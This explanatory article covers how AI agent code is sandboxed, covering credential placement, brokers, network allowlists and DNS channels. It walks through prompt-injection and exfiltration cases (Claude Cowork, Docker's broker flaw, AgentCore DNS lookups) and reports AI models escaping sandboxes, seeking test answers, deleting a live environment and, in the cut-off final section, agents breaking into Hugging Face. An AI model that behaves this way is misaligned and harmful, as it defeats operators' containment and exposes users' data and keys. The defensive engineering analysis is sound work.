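# Sandboxing code run by AI agents: credentials, tenant state, containers, prompts and cleanup

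## What is an agent sandbox, and what is it meant to limit?

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by calling tools, and one of the most useful tools is a way to run programs. For example, to find out which of a company's sales regions shrank most last year, an agent can write a short program, run it over the sales records and report the answer. A sandbox is a restricted environment that engineers provide for running these programs. It has its own files and usually limited network access, so that a program that goes wrong does as little damage as possible outside it.

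Agent sandboxes vary greatly in how much they restrict. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, compared their sandboxes as of July 2026. OpenAI's Codex had the most serious one. Anthropic's Claude Code had one that users had to switch on, while Aider and OpenClaw had none and ran commands directly on the local machine. Hermes, despite having about 642,000 lines of code, had no operating-system isolation of its own and relied on six pluggable back ends for containment.

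### One request from start to finish

Suppose an analyst at a retailer asks the sales question. Her message first goes to the harness, the trusted program that calls the model, routes its tool calls and records the run. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes what happens next in Codex, and other agents work in much the same way. The harness builds a prompt from the question, its standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool. Here it requests a tool and supplies a Python program that loads the sales table and adds up the sales in each region. The harness sends the program to the sandbox, which runs it and returns the output. The harness then appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again.

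If the program crashes, perhaps because the model guessed a column name wrong, the model receives an error message and writes a corrected program. The loop repeats until the model produces a message for the user without another tool call. One question can take many rounds (Bolin says it could take hundreds of tool calls), so production harnesses cap the number of steps, the running time and the cost, as Zhou, Chai and colleagues note in *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026). A surprising share of the agents now in use run on this simple cycle, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

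### Why the program is untrusted

An agent's code is treated as untrusted even when the user means no harm and nothing suggests that the model does. "Untrusted" means that nobody knows before the code runs whether it is safe. NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems* explains that the model follows instructions from input that nobody has vetted, so the code it writes deserves no more trust than that input. A company can review and test an ordinary application for weeks before release, but an agent's program may be only seconds old when it runs, and no person may have read it. *Sandlock* (2026), a paper on confining agent code, points out that a single task may run package installers, test suites and generated snippets dozens of times a minute.

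Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* sorts possible sources of harm into user misuse, model misbehaviour and external attackers. Misuse includes carelessness, such as when a user tells the agent to run a destructive command they don't understand.

Model misbehaviour means a harmful action that no one asked for. Anthropic has seen its Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task, and search a project's history for the answers to a coding test. The company doubts that better models will make this go away, because they make fewer obvious mistakes but are also better at finding routes that nobody thought to forbid. Much of the trouble is less dramatic than an escape. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) surveys 39 papers, one of which measured how often agents take harmless actions outside the scope of their task. The rate reached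 17.1% under realistic prompting. An agent that strays like this with wide permissions could easily do damage.

Outside attackers can attack the software around the model by conventional means, or they can use prompt injection, which is text that an agent reads and wrongly follows as an instruction. This text usually arrives indirectly. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* lists code repositories, proposed code changes, configuration files and the responses of outside tools among its sources. In the sales example, a customer could type a sentence addressed to the model into a comments field, and months later the analyst's program would print it. The harness would then append that output to the same prompt that holds her question. Labels in the prompt mark which parts should get more weight, but the model still has to distinguish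 data from instructions by reading them, and it sometimes makes mistakes.

An injection can also come through the user. In February 2026, a researcher on an internal exercise at Anthropic phished an employee into launching Claude Code with a prompt that looked like a colleague's routine request. One of the set-up steps told the agent to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. A credential is any key, token, password or assigned role that lets its holder use a service. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 trials of the prompt. The harm is hard to attribute to one source, because an attacker wrote the text, a careless user pasted it in, and the model followed it. Anthropic remarks that a human contractor given the same script would have done so too. A barrier that keeps the credentials out of reach or blocks the upload works whichever source is responsible.

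### Likelihood, damage and blast radius

Anthropic splits the risk of an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Training and filters mostly reduce the likelihood, and they do this rather well. On a prompt injection benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, single attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time, but the success rate rose to 5 to 6% after 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses. A very low success rate on one attempt therefore gives limited comfort when the attacker can keep trying.

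An agent's privileges directly determine the risk it can introduce, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five other government agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It gives the example of a procurement agent with broad access to a company's finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises one low-risk tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, and uses them to alter contracts and approve payments.

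Agents are also being given more access. Anthropic writes that its developers now routinely give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused outright a year earlier. If the likelihood of harm falls while the potential damage rises, the total risk can rise or fall.

The potential damage is usually called the blast radius, meaning everything that the code in the sandbox could read, change or destroy if it turned harmful. The answers to four questions define it.

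- **Which data?** The analyst's program might reach one sales table, or the whole data warehouse with the payroll in it.
- **Which operations?** Reading the table is one thing and deleting it another. Anthropic notes that a team can deploy an agent with read-only access to a database far more broadly than one that writes to a live system.
- **Which tenants?** A tenant is one customer or user whose data a shared service must keep apart from everyone else's. If the retailer's analytics supplier serves forty companies, the program might reach one company's records or all forty.
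- **For how long?** A token that expires in an hour gives a thief an hour. The six agencies warn about systems that check permissions only once, at start-up, because an attacker can go on using an approval that no longer reflects what the agent should be allowed to do.

The answers describe a worst case, which stays the same even if the user means well, the model is aligned and failures are rare. Rashidi observes that a perfectly aligned model can still do something dangerous if nothing around it limits its actions. Rashidi also says that an attacker who hijacks a model gains nothing if the surrounding system refuses the action. This is a little too strong, because a hijacked agent can still do whatever the sandbox permits. The permitted actions therefore need as much thought as the forbidden ones.

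### The harness and the sandbox

A sandbox limits damage only if the things worth protecting are outside it, including the harness, the program that supervises the agent's code. *Sandbox Agents*, in OpenAI's developer documentation, assigns model calls, approvals, billing, audit logs and the state needed for crash recovery to the harness. The sandbox gets files, commands, installed packages and, at most, narrow credentials. OpenAI says running both in one place is convenient for a prototype. However, harmful code then runs in the same environment as the program meant to supervise it.

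Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an early version of the company's hosted agent service, in which the harness, the session log and the code Claude generated all shared one container with credentials. An attacker only had to use a prompt injection to get Claude to read its own environment, and could then use the tokens found there to start new sessions without the original restrictions. The session was also lost if the container failed, and to find out why, an engineer had to open a shell in an environment that often held a customer's data.

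The engineers moved the harness out of the sandbox. The harness now calls the sandbox like any other tool, sending a name and an input and receiving text. When a sandbox fails, the harness reports a tool error to the model and can start a replacement. The engineers also put the tokens where the generated code cannot reach them. Although isolation often slows a system, this separation cut the median delay before the model's first output by roughly 60%, because sessions no longer had to wait for a container they might never need.

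### Why checking the tool call is not enough

The harness can inspect the command and arguments in every tool call and refuse bad calls before they run. NVIDIA explains that this isn't enough, because once a command starts a separate process, the harness can't monitor what that process does. In the sales example, the tool call amounts to "run this analysis". The program might then open other files, start further programs or connect to a server, all without a new tool call for the harness to inspect.

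Familiar commands have the same problem. In *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, NVIDIA's red team (a group that attacks systems, with permission, to find weaknesses) describes agents that need to install packages and run tests as part of normal work. Installing a package can run code that the package's author wrote, and a test suite is itself a program. A human or automatic reviewer will tend to approve such requests because developers make them all day, but an attacker who controls the package can choose what code runs.

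A harness can also check the program itself, not just the command that launches it. NVIDIA's red team encountered this defence in PandasAI, a library that turns questions about tables into Python, much as in the analyst's case. The library filtered the generated code for dangerous operations, but the team found that code could still reach them through other libraries that the permitted ones had loaded. The maintainers released a first fix in July 2024, and that November NVIDIA showed them that it could still be bypassed. They later added an extension that runs the code in a container. NVIDIA concludes that filtering is worth keeping as an extra layer but cannot contain the code on its own.

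Lists of forbidden commands do no better in the one large measurement that Rashidi reports. A system called ShellSieve used a language model to propose ways around 1,709 such lists from public GitHub repositories, then tested the proposals in a sandbox. Depending on the type of bypass, between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were fragile. Public lists may be sloppier than those a security team maintains. A list of permitted commands is stricter, but a permitted command can still start a forbidden one, and a check on the outer command will miss it.

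It makes sense to enforce limits in the operating system because its core, the kernel, controls memory, files, devices and processes. A program has to go through the kernel to open a file or a network connection, so a rule at that level covers the analyst's program and every process it starts inside the sandbox, directly or indirectly. However, the kernel doesn't check the purpose of a request, so a program that is allowed to read the sales table can also read it for someone stealing the data.

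The rule also covers only what runs inside the sandbox. When Bolin described Codex in January 2026, its sandbox applied to the shell tool that Codex supplied. Tools that users added through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to external services, ran outside it and had to enforce their own limits. An operator told that an agent "has a sandbox" should probably ask which of its tools run inside it.

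### What a sandbox is made of, and how it goes wrong

Many sandboxes are containers. A container is a group of processes that runs on the host's own kernel but has a separate view of files, processes and network. A virtual machine runs its own kernel on hardware that the host simulates or partitions for it. A microVM is a small virtual machine that starts quickly; *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives a startup time of under 200 milliseconds for the microVMs of one hosting company, E2B. Operators commonly restrict egress, the network traffic that leaves the sandbox, with an allowlist, which names the only destinations permitted, to limit where stolen data can be sent.

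Five engineering mistakes can leave a sandbox weaker than its operators believe. The first is putting every credential inside it, so that a program written to total some sales can also read the key to the payment system. The second is reusing a sandbox across customers, which can let one retailer's agent find another's spreadsheet. The third is treating a container as an unbreakable boundary, when a flaw in the kernel it shares with the host could give the code control of the host. The fourth is relying on written instructions, such as telling the agent never to touch the live database while leaving it a working password. The fifth is failing to shut down the sandbox after collecting the answer, so that a process from Monday's task can still be running on Friday with network access.

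## How can agent code use a service without holding its keys?

Putting every credential inside the sandbox is an easy mistake because it is usually the quickest way to get an agent working. The analyst's program has to log in to the sales database, and if her password is already in the sandbox, the program works the first time. Credentials also often come in unintentionally, with something else the agent needed.

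### How keys get into a sandbox

Many keys arrive in environment variables, which are named values that a program receives when it starts and normally passes on to any program it starts. An agent launched from a developer's terminal therefore gets whatever keys were in the terminal's environment variables. Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) says that agents typically get API tokens through environment variables or mounted secrets files, and calls this the simplest and least secure method.

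An agent with inherited access can do harm even without an attacker. @IT's *「本番データベースが消えた」だけじゃない、AIコーディングエージェントがやらかした暴走“6選* (2026), a Japanese news report, relays an example from Docker, a company that makes container software. In December 2025, an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS) asked Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to fix a small bug in a tool that reports cloud costs. Kiro had an operator's permissions. By Docker's account, it chose to fix the bug by deleting and rebuilding the whole live environment, and the tool was down in AWS's China region for 13 hours.

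Keys can also get into the sandbox through mounted folders. A mount makes a folder on the host appear inside the sandbox, and a developer might mount a whole home directory so that the agent can find the right settings. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* lists credentials that this may expose, including Git passwords in plain text, login files for three large cloud providers, tokens for package registries, and private keys. Making the mount read-only doesn't protect them, because code in the sandbox can still read and steal them. Anthropic suggests copying in only the source files that the task needs.

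Even then, the project may contain keys, often in a file named `.env` that holds database passwords and API keys for the program to load. An agent that reads this file may copy its contents into generated code, log entries or messages to outside services. @IT reports that the security firm GitGuardian found 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits (saved sets of code changes) made in 2025. Commits made with AI help leaked secrets at more than twice the rate of commits by humans alone. Projects built with AI may use more API keys, so this difference doesn't prove that the AI caused the leaks.

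Keys can also enter a sandbox through images, the packaged files from which containers start. If a developer leaves a key in an image, every sandbox started from it has the key, and so does everyone who downloads the image. The security firm Flare examined images uploaded to Docker Hub, the largest public registry, in November 2025. It found exposed keys in 10,456 of them, according to IBTimes UK's *Docker Hub Images Leak Auth Keys*, and access tokens for AI models were the largest category.

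Thieves find these keys quickly. Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (2026) describes an experiment by Billy Tsouvalas and Nick Nikiforakis of Stony Brook University, who published 300 images containing decoy keys for AWS, OpenAI and Anthropic. In the first round of 100 images, the median time before someone used an AWS key was 51 seconds, and the shortest was 7.86 seconds. An image is a stack of file layers, and the bots apparently read the build history, then downloaded and searched only the layers likely to hold credentials. They rarely ran the images. Deleting a key in a later layer doesn't help, because the earlier layer still contains it.

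On a cloud machine, code may be able to get a credential that isn't stored in any file. So that developers don't have to store keys, an operator can attach a role, meaning a set of permissions, to a virtual machine. Programs on the machine can then request temporary credentials with those permissions from the cloud provider's metadata service, a web service available to that machine. However, the service usually responds to any program on the machine that can reach it, so agent code may get permissions that the operator meant for the host. The operator has to block the sandbox's access to the metadata service, and may have to do this separately because a firewall for outbound traffic doesn't always cover it. Anthropic also advises giving the agent's cloud account minimal permissions and routing sensitive access through a proxy, a program that relays network requests.

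People can also tell the agent a password. OpenAI advises developers to treat credentials as part of the sandbox's configuration and keep them out of prompts, instructions and task files. This keeps a key out of the conversation, but code in the sandbox can still read it.

### Why stronger isolation does not help

Suppose the analyst's program runs in a microVM with no flaws. The program can't get out, but it can use a key inside the microVM to make an ordinary request to the payment service, which can't easily tell that request from a legitimate one. If the program sends the key out, a thief can use it from another computer, where none of the sandbox's limits apply. The blast radius then includes everything the key permits, for as long as the key works.

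An attacker may not need to know where the keys are. In August 2025, attackers put malicious code into Nx, a popular build tool. @IT reports that the code checked whether the victim had an AI agent installed and, if so, told the agent to look for GitHub tokens and private keys. The agent had the same access as its user.

### What Anthropic changed, and why

Anthropic's early hosted agent service had this weakness because it kept credentials inside the sandbox. Anthropic decided that the obvious fix, narrowing what each token could do, was not enough because it relies on an assumption about what Claude can't do with a limited token, and Claude keeps getting more capable.

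This argument is partly right. A token that can only read a table cannot be used to delete it, however clever the model is. But engineers can misjudge how much harm the permitted actions could do, because they have to foresee how those actions might be combined, and a more capable model may find a combination they missed. In Anthropic's early design, the permission to start new sessions led to many others. Narrow tokens still limit the damage, but they are a weak main defence if nobody can say confidently what the remaining permissions allow in combination.

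Anthropic therefore put the tokens out of the sandbox's reach. Some credentials are now bundled with a resource, such as a code repository. The others stay in a vault, a protected store outside the sandbox. The harness never handles the vault's credentials either, so a flaw in the harness shouldn't expose them directly.

The redesign also cut the time to the model's first output by roughly 60% at the median and by over 90% at the 95th percentile (the wait that only the slowest 5% of sessions exceed). Part of the old delay came from copying the repository and fetching pending events, which every session did at the start even if it never ran any code.

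These are Anthropic's own figures, and they cover only the wait before the first output. The gain comes from moving the harness, not from hiding the keys. A request sent through a proxy later in the task may take slightly longer than a direct one, but Anthropic gives no figure for that.

### Five ways to give access

Engineers can give the sandbox a weaker token, let it exchange proof of its identity for one, or restrict a login to a single resource. They can also keep the key in a vault behind a tool, or use a credential broker, which adds the key to a request after it leaves the sandbox. The table compares these remedies with leaving a long-lived key in the sandbox.

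| Arrangement | What the code can read | What the code can still do | How access ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-lived key in the sandbox | The key | Anything the key permits, usually from any computer | Someone revokes the key at the service |
| Narrow, short-lived token | The token | The few things the token permits, until it expires | The token expires, or someone revokes it |
| Workload identity | The proof of identity and the token it obtains | What the token permits, and ask for new tokens during the task | The platform cancels the identity, and the last token expires |
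| Login tied to one resource | The resource, and the token too if set-up leaves it in the sandbox | Whatever the login permits on that resource | Someone revokes the login for that resource |
| Vault with a tool proxy | The tool's results | Whatever the tool's options permit, if it can get the agent to call the tool | Someone removes the credential from the vault or ends the session |
| Credential broker | At most a placeholder, plus the service's replies | Send any request that the broker's rules permit | Someone removes the rule or revokes the key |

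### Tokens that the code can read

In the sales example, the database might issue a token that can read only the sales table and expires after an hour. The harness or another trusted program requests the token when the task begins and puts it in the sandbox. Harmful code can copy the token, but can use the copy only to read that table until the token expires.

The Stony Brook experiment gives some evidence that limited permissions discourage thieves. Some of the decoy OpenAI and Anthropic keys had restricted permissions, and Help Net Security reports that nobody made a call that would have spent money with those keys. Attackers emptied the accounts behind unrestricted ones. But the thieves were bots looking for easy profit, and someone targeting a particular company would probably try harder. Limiting permissions also isn't always possible, because some services don't offer narrow ones.

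Workload identity avoids storing a service's key in the sandbox. The platform gives each sandbox a signed statement of what it is, such as "the sandbox running this task for this retailer", often using the OpenID Connect standard. The code sends this statement to the service, which verifies the signature and returns an access token that expires very quickly. When the task ends, the platform can cancel the statement so that it can't be exchanged for more tokens.

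The code can still read both the statement and the token while the task runs, so either could be stolen then. Cloudflare adds that many services don't accept such statements, so a platform has to build its own exchange. The metadata service on a cloud machine has a similar weakness. Detaching the role stops the service from issuing new credentials, but credentials the code has already copied may work until they expire.

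### OpenAI's executor key

Sometimes a key has to be in the sandbox. In OpenAI's design, a program called the executor runs in the sandbox and needs a key to connect the sandbox to OpenAI's service. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* states that agent-generated code can read this key. The key remains readable even in OpenAI's example of a set-up with a broker.

OpenAI limits the damage a stolen executor key can do by allowing it only to connect environments, not to authorize any other action in OpenAI's API. The application has a separate key that can create sessions, call models and, if needed, manage vaults, and OpenAI tells developers to keep that key outside the environment. Someone who stole the executor key could presumably connect their own environment to the developer's project. The harm would depend on whether the application ever sent work or data to that environment. OpenAI recommends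 a dedicated project for each application, which should at least keep a stolen key away from unrelated work.

A secrets manager protects a key in storage, but OpenAI warns that injecting the key into the environment still exposes it to the agent's code. If a sandbox needs a value at startup, OpenAI lets developers mark that value as temporary so that it doesn't persist in saved copies.

### Where a Git token is stored

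A code repository suits a login tied to one resource, because an agent may need to download one repository and send changes back but has no reason to see the company's others. In its engineering post, Anthropic describes using each repository's access token to copy the repository into the sandbox during set-up. It then adds the token to the local Git remote, the saved address Git uses to download and send changes, so Claude can download and send changes without handling the token.

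However, code in the sandbox may be able to read a token even if the model never handles it. Git normally stores remote addresses in a plain text file inside the repository, so if an address includes the token, any program that can open the file can read it. Anthropic's post also says that tokens are never reachable from the sandbox. For both statements to be true, the token must be somewhere else, perhaps in a proxy that the remote points to.

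Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (June 2026) gives a clearer account. It describes a separate vault that holds tokens for GitHub repositories and other tools, and a proxy that fetches and decrypts them only on demand. Anthropic may have changed the design or just described it more carefully. A team can check any such service by connecting a test repository, starting a sandbox and looking for the token in Git's settings.

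If a token has write permission, harmful code can use it to change the repository even when the token is well hidden. An agent that only reviews code should get a read-only login.

### A vault with a tool proxy

With a credential vault, the agent requests an action and a trusted program outside the sandbox performs it. In Anthropic's service, Claude calls outside tools through a dedicated proxy, which receives a token tied to the session. The proxy uses this token to find the right credentials in the vault, calls the outside service and returns the result.

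The tool can also allow far fewer operations than the service behind it. For the sales question, an engineer could write a tool that accepts a year and returns total sales by region. Even a hijacked agent couldn't use it to read the payroll. A tool that accepts any database query would hide the password just as well, but a hijacked agent could still use it to run harmful queries.

The drawback is that someone has to build or configure a tool for each service. Many ordinary programs, such as package installers, are written to contact a server directly, so a broker suits them better.

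### How a broker adds the key

A credential broker works on the network traffic itself:

1. The code sends an ordinary request, with no key or with a placeholder where the key should be.
2. The sandbox's network settings send the request through the broker.
3. The broker checks the request against its rules.
4. If the rules permit the request, the broker adds the real key, forwards the request and passes the reply back.

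Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a broker that runs on the developer's machine. It usually takes the key from the operating system's protected store, and the sandbox receives only a placeholder. LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, also runs its broker outside the sandbox. Its customers can let a sandbox inherit all the permissions the caller can delegate, or list permissions explicitly. Inheriting permissions is convenient, but it brings back the original problem of broad access, even though no key enters the sandbox.

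Encryption makes the broker harder to build. Most requests use HTTPS, which normally encrypts them from the program to the service, so the broker can't add the key. One solution, which Anthropic describes, is to make the sandbox trust the broker's certificate. The broker can then decrypt the request, add the key and encrypt it again. It can also read all of that traffic, so it needs strong protection itself.

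Some programs ignore the settings that direct traffic to a proxy. Anthropic gives the example of a standard function in Node.js (a system for running JavaScript) that ignores them by default. Requests from such programs fail if the sandbox has no other way out, but otherwise they bypass the broker's rules and logs. An operator can redirect traffic at the network level so that it reaches the broker regardless of the program's settings.

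A real token can still enter the sandbox through a login with OAuth, a common system in which a user signs in and a service returns a token. Docker's broker can normally keep that token outside, but a kit, Docker's name for a packaged agent configuration, can turn this protection off. Docker also doesn't support protected OAuth for third-party agents. If the user signs in from inside one of those sandboxes, the real token stays there.

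Docker makes service keys available to all sandboxes by default, and a change to a shared key doesn't reach a running sandbox until the developer recreates it. After a suspected theft, the developer should therefore revoke the key at the service as well as change it on their own machine.

### When Docker's broker sent keys to the wrong place

A flaw in Docker Sandboxes, CVE-2026-136998, shows what can happen when a broker leaves out one check. The product runs coding agents in microVMs and keeps API keys outside the microVMs. Developers can install third-party kits, each of which specifies the services it needs and where the broker should send each service's key. When a kit first needs a key that the developer hasn't approved, Docker asks the developer to approve the destinations and records the answer.

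In Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998* (30 November 2026), the security researcher Peyton Kennedy reported that a kit could get approval once for a legitimate destination and then steal the key through an update. According to Docker's description, reproduced in Intruder's *CVE-2026-136998* (2026), the broker recorded the approved destinations for third-party kits but didn't enforce them when it replaced the placeholder with the real key. A malicious update could keep the name of an approved service and change the destination. The next time the developer launched the kit, the broker would send the key to the attacker's server without prompting for approval again.

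Such an attack could succeed even if the microVM worked perfectly. The code in the sandbox wouldn't have to escape or even see the key, because the trusted program outside would send the key to the attacker. According to SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026), the log didn't show that the broker had added a key to the request, so the theft would look like normal traffic.

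The flaw affected versions from 0.43.0 until 0.55.0, released on 30 November, fixed it. PCQuest counts 13 affected services, including OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub. It also reports that the demonstration used a test Anthropic key and that the findings do not confirm widespread exploitation. Docker rated the flaw medium, at 5.6 out of 10. An attack worked only if the developer had already approved the service and then launched the altered kit. Many users of third-party kits would do both in normal work, so an attacker's main obstacle was getting a malicious update into a kit that people already used.

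The corrected broker enforces the approved destinations, with separate approvals for API keys and OAuth. It also treats an approval that lists no destinations as missing, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务*. This is safer because an incomplete record now blocks the key. Earlier in November, Docker had made a similar change to another feature, custom secrets, so that the broker no longer supplied a secret with no destination attached. Neither change can recover a stolen key, and SC Media relays advice to replace keys if there is any sign of suspicious activity.

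Docker notes that kits using the first version of its format receive the credentials they declare without needing an approval record. A team that relies on the approval step should check which version its kits use.

### What a broker has to check

Even a broker that sends keys only to the right place lets harmful code use the service. The broker can become what security engineers call a "confused deputy", a trusted program tricked into misusing its authority. For example, Docker Sandboxes can connect the sandbox to a program on the host that holds the private SSH keys a developer uses to log in to servers and sign code. Code in the sandbox can't read or copy those keys, but it can request signatures. Harmful code might therefore sign a malicious change in the developer's name or, if the network rules permit the connection, log in to a server that accepts the key.

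The broker first has to identify which tenant a request belongs to. If the analytics supplier serves forty retailers, its broker may hold forty database passwords, and it must never use one retailer's password for another's task. It shouldn't rely on a customer name in the request, because the agent's code can write any name there. Cloudflare's platform supplies the identity of the sandbox that sent the request, and the broker can use it to choose a key and to confine each sandbox to its own part of a shared file store.

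The broker has to check the destination on every request, using the address it is about to send the key to. Docker's flaw arose because the broker treated approval of a service as approval of any address that a kit gave for it. Broad patterns can cause similar problems. For custom secrets, Docker lets developers use a wildcard to cover all of a domain's subdomains, which is safe only if they trust whoever controls each one. Even if the destination is correct, code may be able to steal data by sending it out through an approved service.

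The broker then checks the operation. One of Cloudflare's examples permits only GET requests, which are normally used to read data, and refuses and logs everything else. This is a useful first rule, but the type of request doesn't always reveal its effect. Some services accept searches as POST requests, which are normally used to submit data, and a badly designed service may change something in response to a GET. The broker therefore needs rules that fit the service. For the sales question, it could permit queries on the sales table and refuse any query that touches payroll or changes a record.

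Many small permitted requests can add up to a large loss. A program that totals sales by region and one that copies every customer's purchases may both read the same table. A broker could limit the number of rows returned, the number of requests or the money spent on each task. Help Net Security reports that in the Stony Brook experiment, a single OpenAI key received 143 requests in under 24 hours, which used more than 18 million input tokens and emptied the account. A daily spending limit set close to normal use would have saved most of that money.

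## How do data and attacks leave through permitted network routes?

A credential broker controls the use of a key, but agent code can do harm over the network without any of its operator's keys. If the analyst's program can reach the whole internet, it can send the sales table to any server that accepts it. Operators therefore often start with default-deny egress, which blocks all outgoing traffic from the sandbox, and then permit only the connections the task needs.

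Code inside Claude Code's optional sandbox can read files and write to the project folder, but it has no network access by default. Anthropic found that the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%, because the agent could work within these limits without asking. A strict network rule can therefore make an agent more convenient to use, at least for work that stays on one machine.

### What an allowlist checks

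To enforce an allowlist, the operator closes every route out of the sandbox except one through a proxy. When a program requests a connection, the proxy checks the server's name against the list and either allows or blocks the connection. Unless the proxy decrypts HTTPS traffic, as some credential brokers do, it can't detect whether the program is downloading or uploading a file, or whose account the program is using.

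Permitting a domain therefore permits everything that the server behind it can do. Suppose the analyst's sandbox may contact a large code-hosting site to download a library. The same site lets anyone with a free account create a repository and upload files, so harmful code could copy the sales table into a stranger's repository. Anthropic used to think of its allowlist as a filter on destinations, but now prefers to think of it as a grant of capabilities, because an attacker can use any function of any permitted domain.

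The code may also gain some of the destination's access. A server that fetches pages on request may be able to reach places the sandbox can't. If the code takes control of that server, it can use every connection and credential the server has.

### How files left Cowork through Anthropic's own domain

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, was designed to run code in a virtual machine on the user's computer. The user chooses a folder for it to work in, and the code can access little else. The virtual machine's allowlist included the domain of Anthropic's API, because Cowork needs the API to function.

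Two days after Anthropic released Cowork as a research preview, *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, a report by the security firm PromptArmor, showed how an attacker could get files out through that domain. Willison (2026), who linked to the report on 14 January, called the method a creative workaround. In the demonstration, a user connects a folder of confidential property files, uploads a document found online and asks Cowork to analyse the files. The document contains hidden instructions and an API key for the attacker's own Anthropic account. Without needing anyone's approval, Claude follows the instructions and uses the key to upload a loan estimate to the attacker's file storage at Anthropic.

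The attack didn't break out of the virtual machine, and the proxy worked as designed when it allowed traffic to an approved domain. Cowork keeps the user's credentials outside the virtual machine, but this didn't help because the attacker supplied the key.

PromptArmor ran this demonstration on Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In a separate test, the stronger Opus 4.5 also sent customer records to an attacker's account, so a stronger model wasn't a dependable defence. PromptArmor says researcher Johann Rehberger had reported the same flaw in Claude.ai before Cowork existed, and that Anthropic had acknowledged it without fixing it.

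Anthropic has since added a proxy that intercepts traffic to its API. Each virtual machine gets its own token when it starts a session, and the proxy passes only requests that carry this token. It therefore rejects requests that use an attacker's key, even though they go to the same API. The proxy also blocks request headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something on the code's behalf.

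The new proxy runs inside the virtual machine. Anthropic explains that its servers couldn't do the check because a request from Cowork looks the same there as a request from any other customer's program. The request's origin is visible only inside the virtual machine. But code that gained full control of the machine's operating system could presumably tamper with the proxy.

The repair also covers only one domain. If an administrator adds a file-sharing site to the allowlist, harmful code could upload files to someone else's account there in much the same way. Cloud Security Alliance's *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch* warns that Cowork's web search and web fetch tools bypass the egress controls, and recommends turning web search off unless the work needs it.

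### Why looking up a name can send data out

To contact a server by name, a program first asks a resolver, a service that looks up numerical addresses in the Domain Name System (DNS). If the resolver doesn't already have the answer, it forwards the question to a name server run by or for the domain's owner. An attacker can buy a domain, run its name server and read every question that arrives.

A program can send data out in the names it looks up through DNS, and the answers can carry data back. Each message is tiny, but a program can send thousands of them. A firewall that blocks all direct connections can leave this channel open, because the resolver passes the messages along and the program never connects to the attacker's server.

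Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a hosted service for running agents, includes a Code Interpreter that runs agent code in microVMs. AWS advertised the interpreter's "sandbox" network mode as offering complete isolation with no external access. BeyondTrust's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries* (2026) reports that code in this mode could still look up any public domain name. The security firm's researchers used these lookups to send commands to code in the sandbox and get the results back, without breaking out of the microVM.

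The potential damage depended on the role attached to the interpreter. BeyondTrust found that the default role in AWS's starter kit could read every storage bucket in the customer's account and every secret in its secrets manager. Unit 42, the research group at security company Palo Alto Networks, separately reported the same channel to AWS in November 2025. It observes that customers often attach powerful roles to these interpreters because they trust the promised isolation.

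AWS took seven and a half months to close the channel. BeyondTrust reported it on 1 September 2025, and AWS deployed a fix on 1 November but soon withdrew it, citing "other factors". In December, AWS decided to change the documentation instead of fixing the problem, although it scored the flaw's severity at 7.5 out of 10. AWS publicly said that the service was "operating as expected". Sandbox mode gives code access to S3, Amazon's storage service, and AWS explained that the code needs name lookup to find it.

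This explains why AWS left name lookup on, but not why the resolver had to answer queries for every domain. AWS closed the channel on 15 April 2026, a month after BeyondTrust published its findings, so it seems to have accepted that resolving fewer domains was enough.

AWS's documentation no longer promises that sandbox mode is completely isolated. *Resource management* says the mode has limited external access to AWS services, including S3 for data operations. The console instructions in *Creating an AgentCore Code Interpreter* also describe the access as limited. Neither page mentions name lookup, although Unit 42 quotes an earlier version of the developer guide that did.

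An independent test suggests that the fix works, but that customers could easily have followed AWS's earlier advice only in part and left outside name lookups open. AWS had told customers who wanted complete isolation to use VPC mode, which connects the interpreter to a private network that the customer controls. Gebala, in *AWS Bedrock AgentCore*, tested each mode on 26 April in his own account in AWS's Frankfurt region. Sandbox mode now resolved only AWS names and could connect only to S3. In VPC mode, his private network had no route to the internet, but the interpreter could still look up outside names through AWS's standard resolver. Those lookups stopped when he added a DNS firewall that allowed lookups only for AWS names.

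Gebala showed that the channel was open, but he didn't run a name server to receive data, so he didn't demonstrate a theft. Even so, by late April a customer who had moved to VPC mode for safety without adding the firewall was probably more exposed to this channel than one who had stayed in sandbox mode.

### How a package service became the way out at OpenAI

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandboxes through a service they were allowed to use and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI wrote the engineering account and hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its main findings.

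The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally block such work to measure the models' full ability. Each run had its own container, and the containers couldn't contact public package registries. They installed packages from internal mirrors, chiefly Artifactory, a JFrog package server that OpenAI ran on its own network. Some research workloads could also read web pages through a cache, but Artifactory became the agents' main way out.

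This common design lets the agent install what it needs without connecting its container to the internet. But the package server could make outside connections that the containers couldn't, and OpenAI had given many workloads the same login to it.

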